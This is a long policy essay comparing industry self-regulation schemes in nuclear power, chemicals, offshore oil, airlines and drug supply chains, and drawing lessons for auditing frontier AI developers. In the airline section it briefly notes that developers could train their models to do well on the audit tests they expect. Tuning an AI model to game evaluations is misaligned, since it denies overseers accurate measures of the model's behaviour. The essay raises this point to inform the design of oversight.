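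The NRC saw much the same problems. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 penalty for violations caused by operators' errors, and its senior officials met the chief executive. Management made plans and reassigned staff. INPO found some improvement in October 1986 and raised the rating to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. INPO's inspectors had understood the poor management and attitudes behind this, but they had not discovered how bad conduct in the control room was. That December, INPO finally got to read the company's own interviews and found accounts of operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands. One witness said that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion.

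Outsiders working at the plant had exposed the problem. In late 1986, Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, and when that achieved nothing, they went to the NRC. Their daily presence had revealed more than periodic inspections by experts, which is a good argument for embedding assessors at AI developers. But their presence mattered only because they could report to someone with power over the plant.

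Even the shutdown did not immediately change management's attitude. The company blamed the problems on the plant and resisted the idea that its headquarters was responsible. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the company's executives "the strongest tongue-lashing" his spokesman had ever heard from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). That month INPO rated the plant 5 again. At the closing meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

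Pate then went over his head. He had warned a committee of the board in August that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but its improvements probably would not last. In his January letter, he called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while no one at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders. By the following August, Philadelphia Electric had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988).

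It is hard to say how much of this change INPO caused, because the NRC was also demanding personnel changes throughout the company before it would allow a restart, as Zech explained in 1988. But INPO gave a frank judgement that the company could satisfy the rules and still fail to fix its management, which a regulator checking compliance might have missed.

Peach Bottom is a discouraging test of private enforcement, though. INPO had identified the problem 27 months before the shutdown, and neither low ratings nor private meetings solved it. NEIL had arranged in 1984 to receive the plant's evaluation reports, yet Pate's chronology includes no action by the insurer. Perhaps the threat of losing insurance was too drastic to use against a plant that was still running. The NRC's fine and its meetings with the chief executive had not worked either, and the company was able to ignore the problem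 until the plant was ordered to shut down.

### Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure water. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, and inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant during that time without preventing the near-disaster.

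Management at Peach Bottom ignored accurate warnings, whereas the overseers at Davis-Besse did not warn clearly enough of the danger. A second inspector adds less protection if both inspectors share the same assumptions or rely on the plant's staff to recognise warning signs.

INPO responded by examining the failures in safety culture that had contributed to the damage. It told all plants to discuss the case with their managers, regularly assess their own attitudes to safety and investigate abnormal conditions they could not readily explain. INPO teams then checked each station's response. In 2003, INPO began specialist visits that looked for this kind of corrosion, and in 2005 it based its performance objectives on a new set of safety culture principles. An industry-wide body can spread a lesson quickly, but this one came very late, after the damage had occurred.

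### Confidentiality and the Critical Mass case

Members must not distribute INPO's evaluation reports outside their companies, and they avoid using INPO documents in lawsuits. The reasoning is that people will be more candid if they don't expect their words to appear in the press or in court. A utility that expected every criticism to become public might bring lawyers to the closing meeting.

This secrecy was challenged because INPO voluntarily gave some reports to the NRC, and the Freedom of Information Act lets Americans request documents held by federal agencies. In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested a series of INPO reports on the construction and operation of nuclear plants. The NRC refused, citing the law's exemption for confidential business information.

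Litigation over the refusal lasted eight years, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). Under the existing test, an agency had to show that disclosure would make such information harder to obtain in future or would cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied it. A trial court ruled for the NRC twice, but each time appeal judges found the evidence insufficient.

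The full appeals court for the District of Columbia then reheard the case and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in August 1992. It kept the old test for information that companies must give the government but set an easier one for information they volunteer, which an agency can withhold if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The court reasoned that companies might otherwise stop volunteering information. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

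The ruling let a private scheme share its reports with a regulator without making them public. It also gave companies a reason to prefer voluntary arrangements, because the same information had less protection if the regulator demanded it. A later Supreme Court ruling reduced this difference. Bloomberg Law's *Impact of 2019 FOIA Litigation on Private Parties* (2020) explains that agencies no longer have to show substantial competitive harm, although it remained unclear whether the government must first promise to keep the information confidential.

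The confidentiality that encourages candour also keeps important safety information from the public. People living near a plant cannot find out its rating from INPO, and researchers cannot easily test whether low ratings predict accidents. METR is free to publish its views on Anthropic's practices, which gives outsiders more information than INPO normally does, even with redactions.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

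US plants became much safer and more reliable after INPO's creation. INPO reports that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

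These figures cannot show how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience and replaced troublesome equipment, such as steam generators. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, attributes the improvement over the previous twenty years to the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a change in regulation that focused attention on the largest risks.

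The measures are also only partly about safety. A plant earns more when it runs without interruption, and an INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Utilities therefore had good commercial reasons to fix many of these problems. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased output. Results from such a model depend on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

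The evidence for the value of sharing information is more direct. Plants send INPO more than 2,000 reports of operating problems a year, which INPO analyses to warn other plants. At one station, an INPO team checking whether managers had acted on an earlier warning found a transformer fault that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure. The example comes from INPO itself, but it is plausible that warnings from one plant help others, because many use similar equipment. Access to these warnings also gives good operators a reason to value membership, even though it no longer sets them apart.

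Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO. Rees argued that INPO had built a community with shared professional standards, in which managers cared what their peers thought of them. He also stressed that INPO relied on the NRC's power in the background. Peach Bottom supports both points, especially the second. Rees explains convincingly how INPO influences managers, but he does not establish how many accidents it has prevented, and he wrote before Davis-Besse showed what the community could overlook.

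Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that INPO improved safety, but it cannot separate INPO's contribution from the regulator's.

### How far the model fits AI

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. It concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important part in reducing the risks of frontier AI because they use the developers' own expertise and resources. It makes five recommendations to industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

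Staff lending would be the hardest part of INPO to copy. Utilities traditionally sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer visiting another company's plant was not working for a competitor. Deregulation later made some utilities competitors, but INPO says they kept sharing safety information while keeping some data on costs and power sales private. Competition alone need not ruin a scheme if members can separate safety information from commercial secrets.

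Frontier developers would find that separation much harder. A few manufacturers supplied reactors to many utilities, so visiting engineers already knew the basic designs, and a fault at one plant was often relevant to others. AI developers keep their designs and training methods secret. Anthropic limits what even METR can see of its models' architecture, so it would be unlikely to welcome a visiting team of OpenAI engineers.

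INPO is having trouble recruiting new reactor companies, which look more like AI developers than like utilities. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join. An adviser to another start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to a system built around large reactors, and that the company wanted to see the NRC's rules for small ones first. These companies have not yet benefited from INPO's work on reliability, and several may see INPO as more red tape.

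Frontier developers also lack a regulator like the NRC, which could keep Peach Bottom closed until its owner made changes. INPO may soon have less regulatory support too, because the NRC plans to cut back its plant inspections. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended such changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But despite INPO's inspections, Peach Bottom's management changed only after the NRC had shut the plant.

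## Chemicals and offshore oil: schemes run by a trade association

US chemical makers gave the jobs of auditing and lobbying to one organisation, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, whereas the US nuclear industry keeps its auditor, INPO, separate from its lobby group. A few sulphuric acid producers founded the association's predecessor in 1872 to protect members from harmful regulation. By the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output.

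The members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, almost five years after the Bhopal gas leak. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

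Trade associations do not usually police the companies that fund them. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter on trade association codes, finds that associations have done so only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. She also notes that companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining, so strict membership terms may drive them away.

### Codes without inspectors

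Every company had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in the US association. Many other countries' chemical associations had no such condition, according to a case study in *Voluntary Codes*, which ranks Canada's version among the most rigorous. American companies supported the programme through their ordinary dues, which depended on chemical sales, and each paid its own costs of meeting the codes.

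The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the safe use of products, and emergency planning with local communities. They specified which procedures and specialists companies should have, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

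Companies also assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association expected continued progress but let companies "move at the pace that's right for them". One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled no one for this when King and Lenox wrote.

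The association relied on peer pressure instead, and held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could identify laggards and offer them help. In 1996 it added a voluntary review by industry peers, which checked whether a company had suitable management systems. The reviewers did not look for legal violations or measure emissions.

In 1992 campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group tested the programme's openness by phoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that Responsible Care required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. When the group repeated the test in 1998, two years after peer review began, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required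 information.

The association also had a panel of outside advisers, which it abolished in 2000. A former member, writing in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, concluded from seven years on the panel that self-regulation could do some good but left companies too many opportunities for abuse.

### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox could test the programme because US plants must report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government. They examined 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

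Raw emissions would have been a poor measure, since chemicals differ greatly in toxicity and big plants emit more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by how little of it must spill before the law requires an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business:

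relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. The researchers averaged these scores for each firm, giving more weight to its larger plants, and tracked the average from year to year.

When the programme began, members polluted more than comparable firms. They were also larger, more focused on chemicals and better known, judging by whether business students recognised their names or brands. Well-known companies had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, while heavy polluters may have wanted the protection of a respectable programme. King and Lenox did not find that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

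Members also improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. The gap was small but statistically significant, at about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly change. The comparison adjusted for size, initial pollution and other measured characteristics, but the firms that chose to join may have had some unmeasured reason for finding improvement harder.

To deal with that problem, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms. The estimate was still in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant. Most members had belonged throughout the period, so this test depended on the few that joined or left. They therefore hesitate to say that the programme slowed improvement, but are more confident that it did not speed improvement up.

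The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions nearly halved over the period, so a company could truthfully advertise large reductions. But the improvement seems to have come mainly from non-members. After the researchers adjusted for size and other characteristics, non-members' annual cuts were about 11 percentage points larger in 1990–96 than in the late 1980s, while members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked worse than they were.

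King and Lenox warn that this kind of study, which needs public data, would be almost impossible in many industries. Outsiders have no comparable data for ranking frontier developers. If those developers adopted a similar programme and it made no difference, it might take years to find out.

### Why polluters might join

King and Lenox describe membership as a form of insurance, because after an accident a company can cite the programme as evidence that it took reasonable care. If membership also eases pressure from regulators and campaigners, the company may do less than it would have done without joining.

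In a 2003 comparison of four trade associations, Lenox and Nash studied which companies choose to join such programmes, a choice that studies of a programme's effects have to correct for. They found that Responsible Care attracted disproportionately polluting firms, but that the forest and paper industry's programme, which had a more credible threat of expulsion, did not. Four programmes are too few to separate the effect of sanctions from other differences between the industries. Still, the result fits the theory that membership means something only if it is burdensome for poor performers.

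### Separating the programme from its members

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to estimate how membership itself affected emissions. They objected that King and Lenox's most careful comparison relied on too few firms and poor output data. Plants had to report how production changed each year, but a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

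To get around this, the researchers looked for factors that would push a company towards joining without directly affecting emissions at the plant being studied, which economists call instrumental variables. One such factor is pressure on a company's other plants. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then enrolled too, though nothing else has changed there. If the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner or dirtier than similar plants, the programme is a plausible cause. The researchers also used a company's membership of the association before Responsible Care existed, and the share of other plants in its line of business that were in the programme.

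The method relies on the strong assumption that a company does not copy pollution controls from one plant to another. If Dow found a better filter in New Jersey, it might well install it in Louisiana. Statistical tests showed no sign that the instruments were invalid, though no test can prove them valid.

This early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction, members' plants polluted about 20% more per employee. After it, the gap fell to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent effect of membership therefore came from which companies joined. The programme's true effect was likely between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase in pollution.

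The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and was less favourable to the programme. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated effect equalled about four years of that decline. The difference between the two versions suggests that the figure depends heavily on the sample and the statistical choices, but neither version offers much support for the claim that Responsible Care reduced emissions.

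The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Using data on 2,963 plants over the same years, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. Another method, which matched members with similar non-members, suggested a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

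Companies' own interests may explain why the programme did better on accidents than on emissions. An explosion damages the owner's plant and stops production, so managers have a reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours instead. Frontier developers may similarly welcome advice on preventing theft of their models, but need firmer checks where a precaution mostly protects other people.

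The benefit may not have lasted, though. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme mainly helped early adopters or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Certification arrives

By 2002, government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Some companies had by then begun to distance themselves from the programme.

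In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. Audits began in earnest in 2005, and every member had to complete its first by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited firms audited both headquarters and individual plants. Members could certify against the association's own management system or combine it with ISO 14001, the international environmental standard. The association also began to require members to disclose environmental information publicly.

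Academic criticism may have contributed to the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered that research, Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care for the association, replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. He also mentioned a new security programme with outside verification and Responsible Care's recognition at that year's UN summit in Johannesburg.

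It was a reasonable reply to a study whose data ended in 1996, but later studies also found no clear benefit from certification.

Vidovic and colleagues measured how much members' emissions changed after certification and subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new federal rule. They also used instrumental variables because companies still chose whether to belong. In the version published in 2019, which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In an earlier draft, they reported that emissions were falling in both groups but remained higher at members' plants.

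Certification does not seem to have improved safety either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant change in accidents.

These results do not rule out a modest benefit. They are also compatible with Potoski and Prakash's finding that ISO 14001 certification improved compliance with the law, because a plant can comply with its permits without cutting its total emissions. Responsible Care auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but the company could choose undemanding goals. An audit against a frontier developer's own safety policy would have the same weakness.

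### The oil commission's proposal

The offshore oil industry faced a similar choice after 20 April 2010, when a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed eleven workers. Oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. The US government suspended deepwater drilling, including by companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. Its report, *Deep Water*, published in January 2011, called for a stronger regulator and for an industry safety institute similar to INPO. The institute would set demanding standards, inspect companies against them and hold chief executives responsible for the results. The commission intended the institute to supplement government oversight.

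The commission also wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. API had long written technical standards that companies and regulators used. The commission thought API's lobbying compromised this work, because stricter standards could raise costs for the members it represented. It found that API had increasingly limited its safety proposals to what almost every operator could already achieve. API had also resisted government rules that might have made drilling safer.

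The commission recognised that the nuclear model would be harder to apply to oil:

- **Proprietary technology.** Oil companies compete for leases and guard the methods that help them find and extract oil. They would be reluctant to let rivals' engineers inspect their operations. The commission's answer was that safety itself should not be proprietary.
- **Varied firms.** Offshore companies range from global majors to small independents, and one well can involve an operator, a rig owner and several specialist contractors.
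- **Antitrust fears.** Competitors that agree on common practices or punish one another risk breaking competition law.

Antitrust risk need not prevent a scheme. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, written when he chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Robert Pitofsky warned that companies could use self-regulation to damage rivals they feared they could not beat in the market. But he also argued that exaggerated readings of antitrust law should not block legitimate schemes, and that clear and fair procedures help prevent abuse. A safety body would face less legal risk if it applied published criteria to every member and kept prices and business plans out of its meetings.

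Frontier developers are secretive, like the oil companies, but they are fewer and more alike, so it should be easier to write one standard for all of them.

### A safety centre inside API

The industry accepted the idea of a safety body but not the commission's condition that it be independent. In 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. API argued that it already had the technical staff and decades of experience in writing standards, and that the centre would work separately from its lobbyists. Building on API's existing staff and standards work was also quicker than starting a new body while companies were trying to resume drilling.

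The centre's audits examine a company's safety and environmental management system, meaning its procedures for identifying hazards, managing changes, training workers, handling emergencies and investigating accidents. API, a lobby group, had published voluntary recommendations for such systems in 1993. In October 2010, before the centre existed, the Interior Department made these recommendations compulsory for operators in US federal waters, and they became much of the legal standard.

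The original rule let operators use their own qualified staff as auditors. A 2013 revision, which took full effect in June 2015, required an accredited outside firm to lead each audit. Operators must repeat the audit at least every three years and send the findings and a plan for correcting any deficiencies to the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Operators still hire and pay the audit firm, and their own employees can serve on the team under its independent leader.

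The Center for Offshore Safety accredits the audit firms by setting requirements for auditors' training and experience and checking whether the firms meet them. The regulator recognises this accreditation, so an operator cannot simply hire a consultant it expects to be lenient. The centre also certifies members that pass its audits. It collects reports of accidents and near misses and publishes lessons from them without naming the companies.

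This arrangement is stricter than early Responsible Care in that the government still requires an audit from an oil company that leaves the centre, whereas a chemical company could avoid the codes by leaving its association. The regulator also sees the results and can punish a company that does not fix its problems.

It is harder to tell whether the audits prevent accidents. The federal rule applied to all operators at once, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of unaudited companies. Major blowouts are also rare, so several years without one are only weak evidence that the audits work.

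### Auditing and lobbying under one roof

A trade association has advantages in running a safety scheme. It already has members, staff and income, and it can make participation a condition of membership. Companies may also tell it things they would hide from a regulator. Nick Basta argued in the trade magazine Chemical Processing that even if the Responsible Care programme began as an attempt to head off regulation, its compulsory audits had taken it well beyond the optional measures that other industries offered.

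The conflict of interest is nonetheless serious. An association that expels a company loses its dues and some political influence, and publishing a company's failures helps people who want stricter laws. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members by changing public perceptions without solving the underlying problem. The chemical association's reluctance to expel anyone is consistent with this conflict, although antitrust law also limited its power to punish.

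Neither case isolates the effect of the schemes' ties to lobby groups. Responsible Care also had vague codes and, at first, no outside auditors, and adding auditors did not produce a measurable improvement while the association stayed in charge. An independent institute with equally undemanding standards might have done no better. In offshore oil, the government has taken over the decisions that a lobby group is least suited to make, such as whether a company can refuse an audit. But API still influences what auditors look for and who is qualified to do the work, so the regulator needs enough expertise to notice when the audit criteria or the auditor qualifications are too lenient.

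## Airlines and drug makers: one audit accepted by many companies

Airlines, like chemical makers, belong to a trade association that audits its members. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) launched its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. IATA wanted to make flying safer and to stop airlines from repeatedly auditing each other.

Many airlines sell seats on flights that a partner operates, an arrangement called codesharing, so they have good reason to check the partners that will carry their passengers. Without a shared audit, an airline with ten partners might receive ten audit teams asking much the same questions and send out ten of its own. Under IOSA, IATA audits an airline every two years, and any partner can ask to see the report. IATA claims this has saved the industry more than 6,400 audits, though it is hard to know how many of these the airlines would have carried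 out.

Regulators have added to the demand. IATA (2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses IOSA when approving foreign codeshare partners, and that European and Chinese authorities also use it to oversee codeshares.

### How an airline gets on the registry

IOSA has 916 standards. They cover management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo and security, according to *ISSA and IOSA information* from ALTA, the Latin American and Caribbean airline association. Most of the technical requirements come from IATA's own publications and the rules of the UN's aviation agency. Where a standard draws on both US and European regulations, IATA adopts the less strict requirement, according to its *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024). This makes the standards easier for airlines around the world to accept, but an airline can pass without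 meeting the stricter requirement.

IATA plans at least 30 auditor-days to audit an airline, during a week when the airline is operating flights. The auditors check that the airline has written each requirement into its procedures and that staff follow it. They interview managers and ordinary employees, read records and watch some operations, including flights and simulator sessions.

An airline must fix any breach of a standard, but it does not have to fix a departure from a "recommended practice". It has 45 days to agree a plan of corrections with IATA. A new applicant has up to a year from the end of the audit visit to finish the corrections, and cannot join the registry until IATA has verified every one. Registration lasts two years. IATA removes an airline that has not completed its next audit and corrections by then, although it can grant extra time in unusual circumstances.

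Airlines must also tell IATA within 30 days about accidents, regulatory sanctions and financial trouble. IATA can then suspend a registration or order another audit at the airline's expense.

The public IOSA registry lists the airlines that have passed, with notes on matters such as suspensions. It does not rank them, so an airline that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. INPO's ratings, by contrast, let a nuclear utility's chief executive see how the plant compares with others.

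As of May 2026, the registry listed 449 airlines, 94 of which were not IATA members. Every IATA member must stay registered to keep its membership, which gives IATA more power over its members than the chemical association had while its members assessed themselves. Antitrust law can restrict this kind of rule.

### IATA takes over the auditing

Airlines used to have more say over who audited them. Under the October 2023 edition of IATA's *IOSA Program Manual*, either IATA or an outside company it had accredited could audit an airline. IATA assigned a company for the airline's first audit, but the airline usually chose one for later audits. It could not use the same company twice in a row unless IATA assigned that company. The auditing company could also visit beforehand to help the airline prepare.

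The ban on consecutive audits meant that an audit company could not win an airline's next contract by being lenient. Leniency might still help it win the contract after that, and a reputation for leniency might attract other airlines.

Since October 2024, only IATA has conducted IOSA audits. IATA selects the audit team, and the airline can reject one auditor without giving a reason. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the airline, have close relatives affiliated with it, or have recently done consulting work for it that overlaps with the audit. The airline still pays the full cost. According to an undated ALTA guide, a first audit costs about $75,000, plus the auditors' travel.

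An airline that pays for an audit can therefore no longer choose its auditor. A conflict of interest remains, because IATA represents the airlines it audits, and an airline that dislikes IATA's judgement could complain through the association's channels. IATA has a quality assurance programme that is separate from IOSA's management, but IATA runs both.

At about the same time, in 2022, IATA began moving to "risk-based" audits, which concentrate on the standards that matter most for each airline. IATA first gives each standard a high, medium or low priority for the industry as a whole, then adjusts the priorities for each airline before a renewal audit. Only the auditors see these priorities, so the airline cannot prepare for the important items and neglect the others. A similar rule would be useful in audits of frontier developers, which could otherwise train their models to do well on the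 tests they expect.

The auditors also judge how well an airline's safety systems work, and give it a separate report on this.

IATA reports that the 229 risk-based audits in 2025 found, on average, twice as many breaches as conventional audits, despite covering fewer standards. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the new method. Under the 2023 rules, IATA's own auditors did the risk-based audits while outside companies did the conventional ones, and IATA's auditors may have been stricter. Either way, the conventional audits had probably missed many breaches.

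### Releasing a report to another airline

The audited airline owns its report and decides who can read it. Suppose airline A wants to codeshare with airline B. A requests B's report through IATA's online platform, B authorises the release, and A signs a non-disclosure agreement with IATA. A regulator that asks IATA for the report must give its reason and get B's permission.

IATA will not release a report to a company if the law could force that company to make it public. This should prevent a court fight like the one over INPO's reports.

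Airline A remains as responsible for its decision as if it had audited B itself. It must keep monitoring B and ask B directly about anything the report does not resolve. This is sensible because dozens of partners sharing an audit could otherwise each assume that someone else was monitoring B.

IATA splits the cost differently in ISAGO, its audit scheme for companies that provide ground services at airports. Those companies pay for the audits, and airlines pay a subscription to read the reports. Twenty-one airline groups said in 2024 that they had cancelled 446 of their own audits because of the scheme. Charging airlines as well seems fairer than charging only the inspected companies, because the airlines save money on audits.

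### Why the accident figures prove less than IATA claims

Airlines on the IOSA registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. IATA says the rate for registered airlines has been almost three times better since 2005, so the gap is unlikely to be the result of one unusual year. IATA concludes that global standards improve safety.

They may well do so, but these figures cannot show it, because the two groups probably differed before any audit. An airline needs money and capable staff to document its compliance with hundreds of standards and fix whatever the auditors find. Such airlines are also more likely to have newer aircraft, better training and stricter regulators at home. Responsible Care had the opposite bias because it attracted heavier polluters.

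Removals could widen the gap further. If an airline neglects its repairs and IATA drops it from the registry, its later accidents are counted in the unregistered group.

A better test would follow airlines before and after their first audit, and compare them with similar airlines that had not yet joined. Accidents are so rare that this comparison would need many years of data. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting less serious events, such as unstable landings, if airlines were willing to share the records.

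A codeshare partner can use the registry without knowing whether the audit itself prevents accidents, because choosing a registered airline is sensible if registered airlines are safer for any reason. But a government deciding whether to require the audit for every airline needs to know whether the audit makes them safer.

### How drug makers share an audit

Drug companies have a similar problem with their suppliers, because several competitors may buy ingredients from the same factory. In 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, was linked to deaths in the United States and drew attention to how little some drug makers knew about their supply chains. Companies then formed a non-profit consortium, Rx-360. Its *Joint Audit Program Legislative Brief* (2026) presents the consortium's standardised audits as a way to improve transparency and reduce duplication.

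Rx-360 finds companies that want an audit of the same site, matches them confidentially and divides the cost among them. According to Rx-360's *Joint Audit Program Sponsoring Guide* (2026), the work then goes as follows:

1. With the sponsors in place, Rx-360 asks the supplier for possible dates.
2. Rx-360 picks an auditor who is available and has the right expertise, and reviews the choice.
3. The auditor inspects the site and writes a draft report.
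4. The sponsors can comment on the draft before Rx-360 makes it final.
5. Rx-360 delivers the final documents and manages the follow-up on corrective actions.

An audited company that could edit its own report would be tempted to remove criticism. Sponsors buy from the supplier and usually want to know its faults, so their comments on the report are less worrying. A sponsor might still prefer a mild report if it has no other source for an ingredient and would have to explain to regulators why it kept buying after a harsh one.

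Other companies can license the report later, but only if the supplier agrees. According to CPHI Online's undated trade article *Rx-360 Makes Available Additional Supplier Audit Reports for Purchase*, the supplier gives permission through an addendum to its confidentiality agreement, and a licence costs $2,500 for Rx-360 members and $5,000 for others. Buyers also receive the supplier's plan for correcting problems and the auditors' CVs, and Rx-360 says in *Licensable Audit Reports* that it will notify them when the supplier completes its corrections.

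Suppliers benefit from having fewer visits. In a case study published by Rx-360 (2024), an anonymous supplier counted 85 licensed reports in 2023 and estimated that these saved it $425,000, or $5,000 each. Its annual membership cost $6,957, and it also paid to sponsor three audits. Rx-360 had an interest in publishing the supplier's estimate, but even a much smaller saving per report would have covered the membership fee.

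### What each sponsor pays

Suppose an audit costs $15,000 and the sponsors split the bill equally, both of which are assumptions invented for this example. The last column compares each sponsor's share with the published $2,500 fee that a member would pay to license the report later.

| Sponsors | Share of each sponsor | Compared with waiting for a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | $12,500 more |
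| 2 | $7,500 | $5,000 more |
| 3 | $5,000 | $2,500 more |
| 6 | $2,500 | the same |
| 10 | $1,500 | $1,000 less |

A second sponsor saves the first sponsor $7,500, but a tenth saves each of the other nine only about $167. Most of the savings from sharing therefore come from the first few sponsors.

The table also shows a free-riding problem. With fewer than six sponsors, a member spends less by letting others pay for the audit and then licensing the report itself. If every company waits, there is no report to license. A higher licence fee would encourage companies to sponsor, but would also make some more likely to send their own auditors instead.

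Sponsors get several benefits that later buyers do not. They can have a site inspected when they need it, comment on the draft report, and earn credits towards later audits. A manager at the drug company GSK says in a testimonial in Rx-360's *About the Joint Audit Program* that these credits significantly reduced what his company paid. A company that waits to buy the report also risks the supplier refusing to license it.

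### Keeping competitors' secrets apart

Confidential matching matters because a company's interest in a particular factory could reveal which drug it plans to make. The supplier also needs protection, since an auditor may see manufacturing methods that the supplier's rivals would like to copy. Rx-360 says these safeguards usually make it very difficult to speed up an audit.

Confidentiality also helps companies comply with antitrust law. Competitors can generally share the cost of gathering facts about a supplier with little legal risk, but they could break the law if they used the audit to agree on prices or jointly boycott the supplier. They can lower that risk by keeping prices out of the process and deciding separately whether to buy. IATA's rules support separate decisions by making each airline responsible for any business decision it bases on a shared report.

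Frontier developers would need something similar for audits of their shared suppliers, such as data centre operators. Audits of the developers themselves would be harder to arrange this way, because they would examine each company's secrets.

### Do AI customers want the audit?

Both schemes began with buyers who needed the information. Airlines wanted to know whether their partners were safe, and drug makers were accountable for their ingredients. A shared audit saved these buyers money they were already spending or expected to spend.

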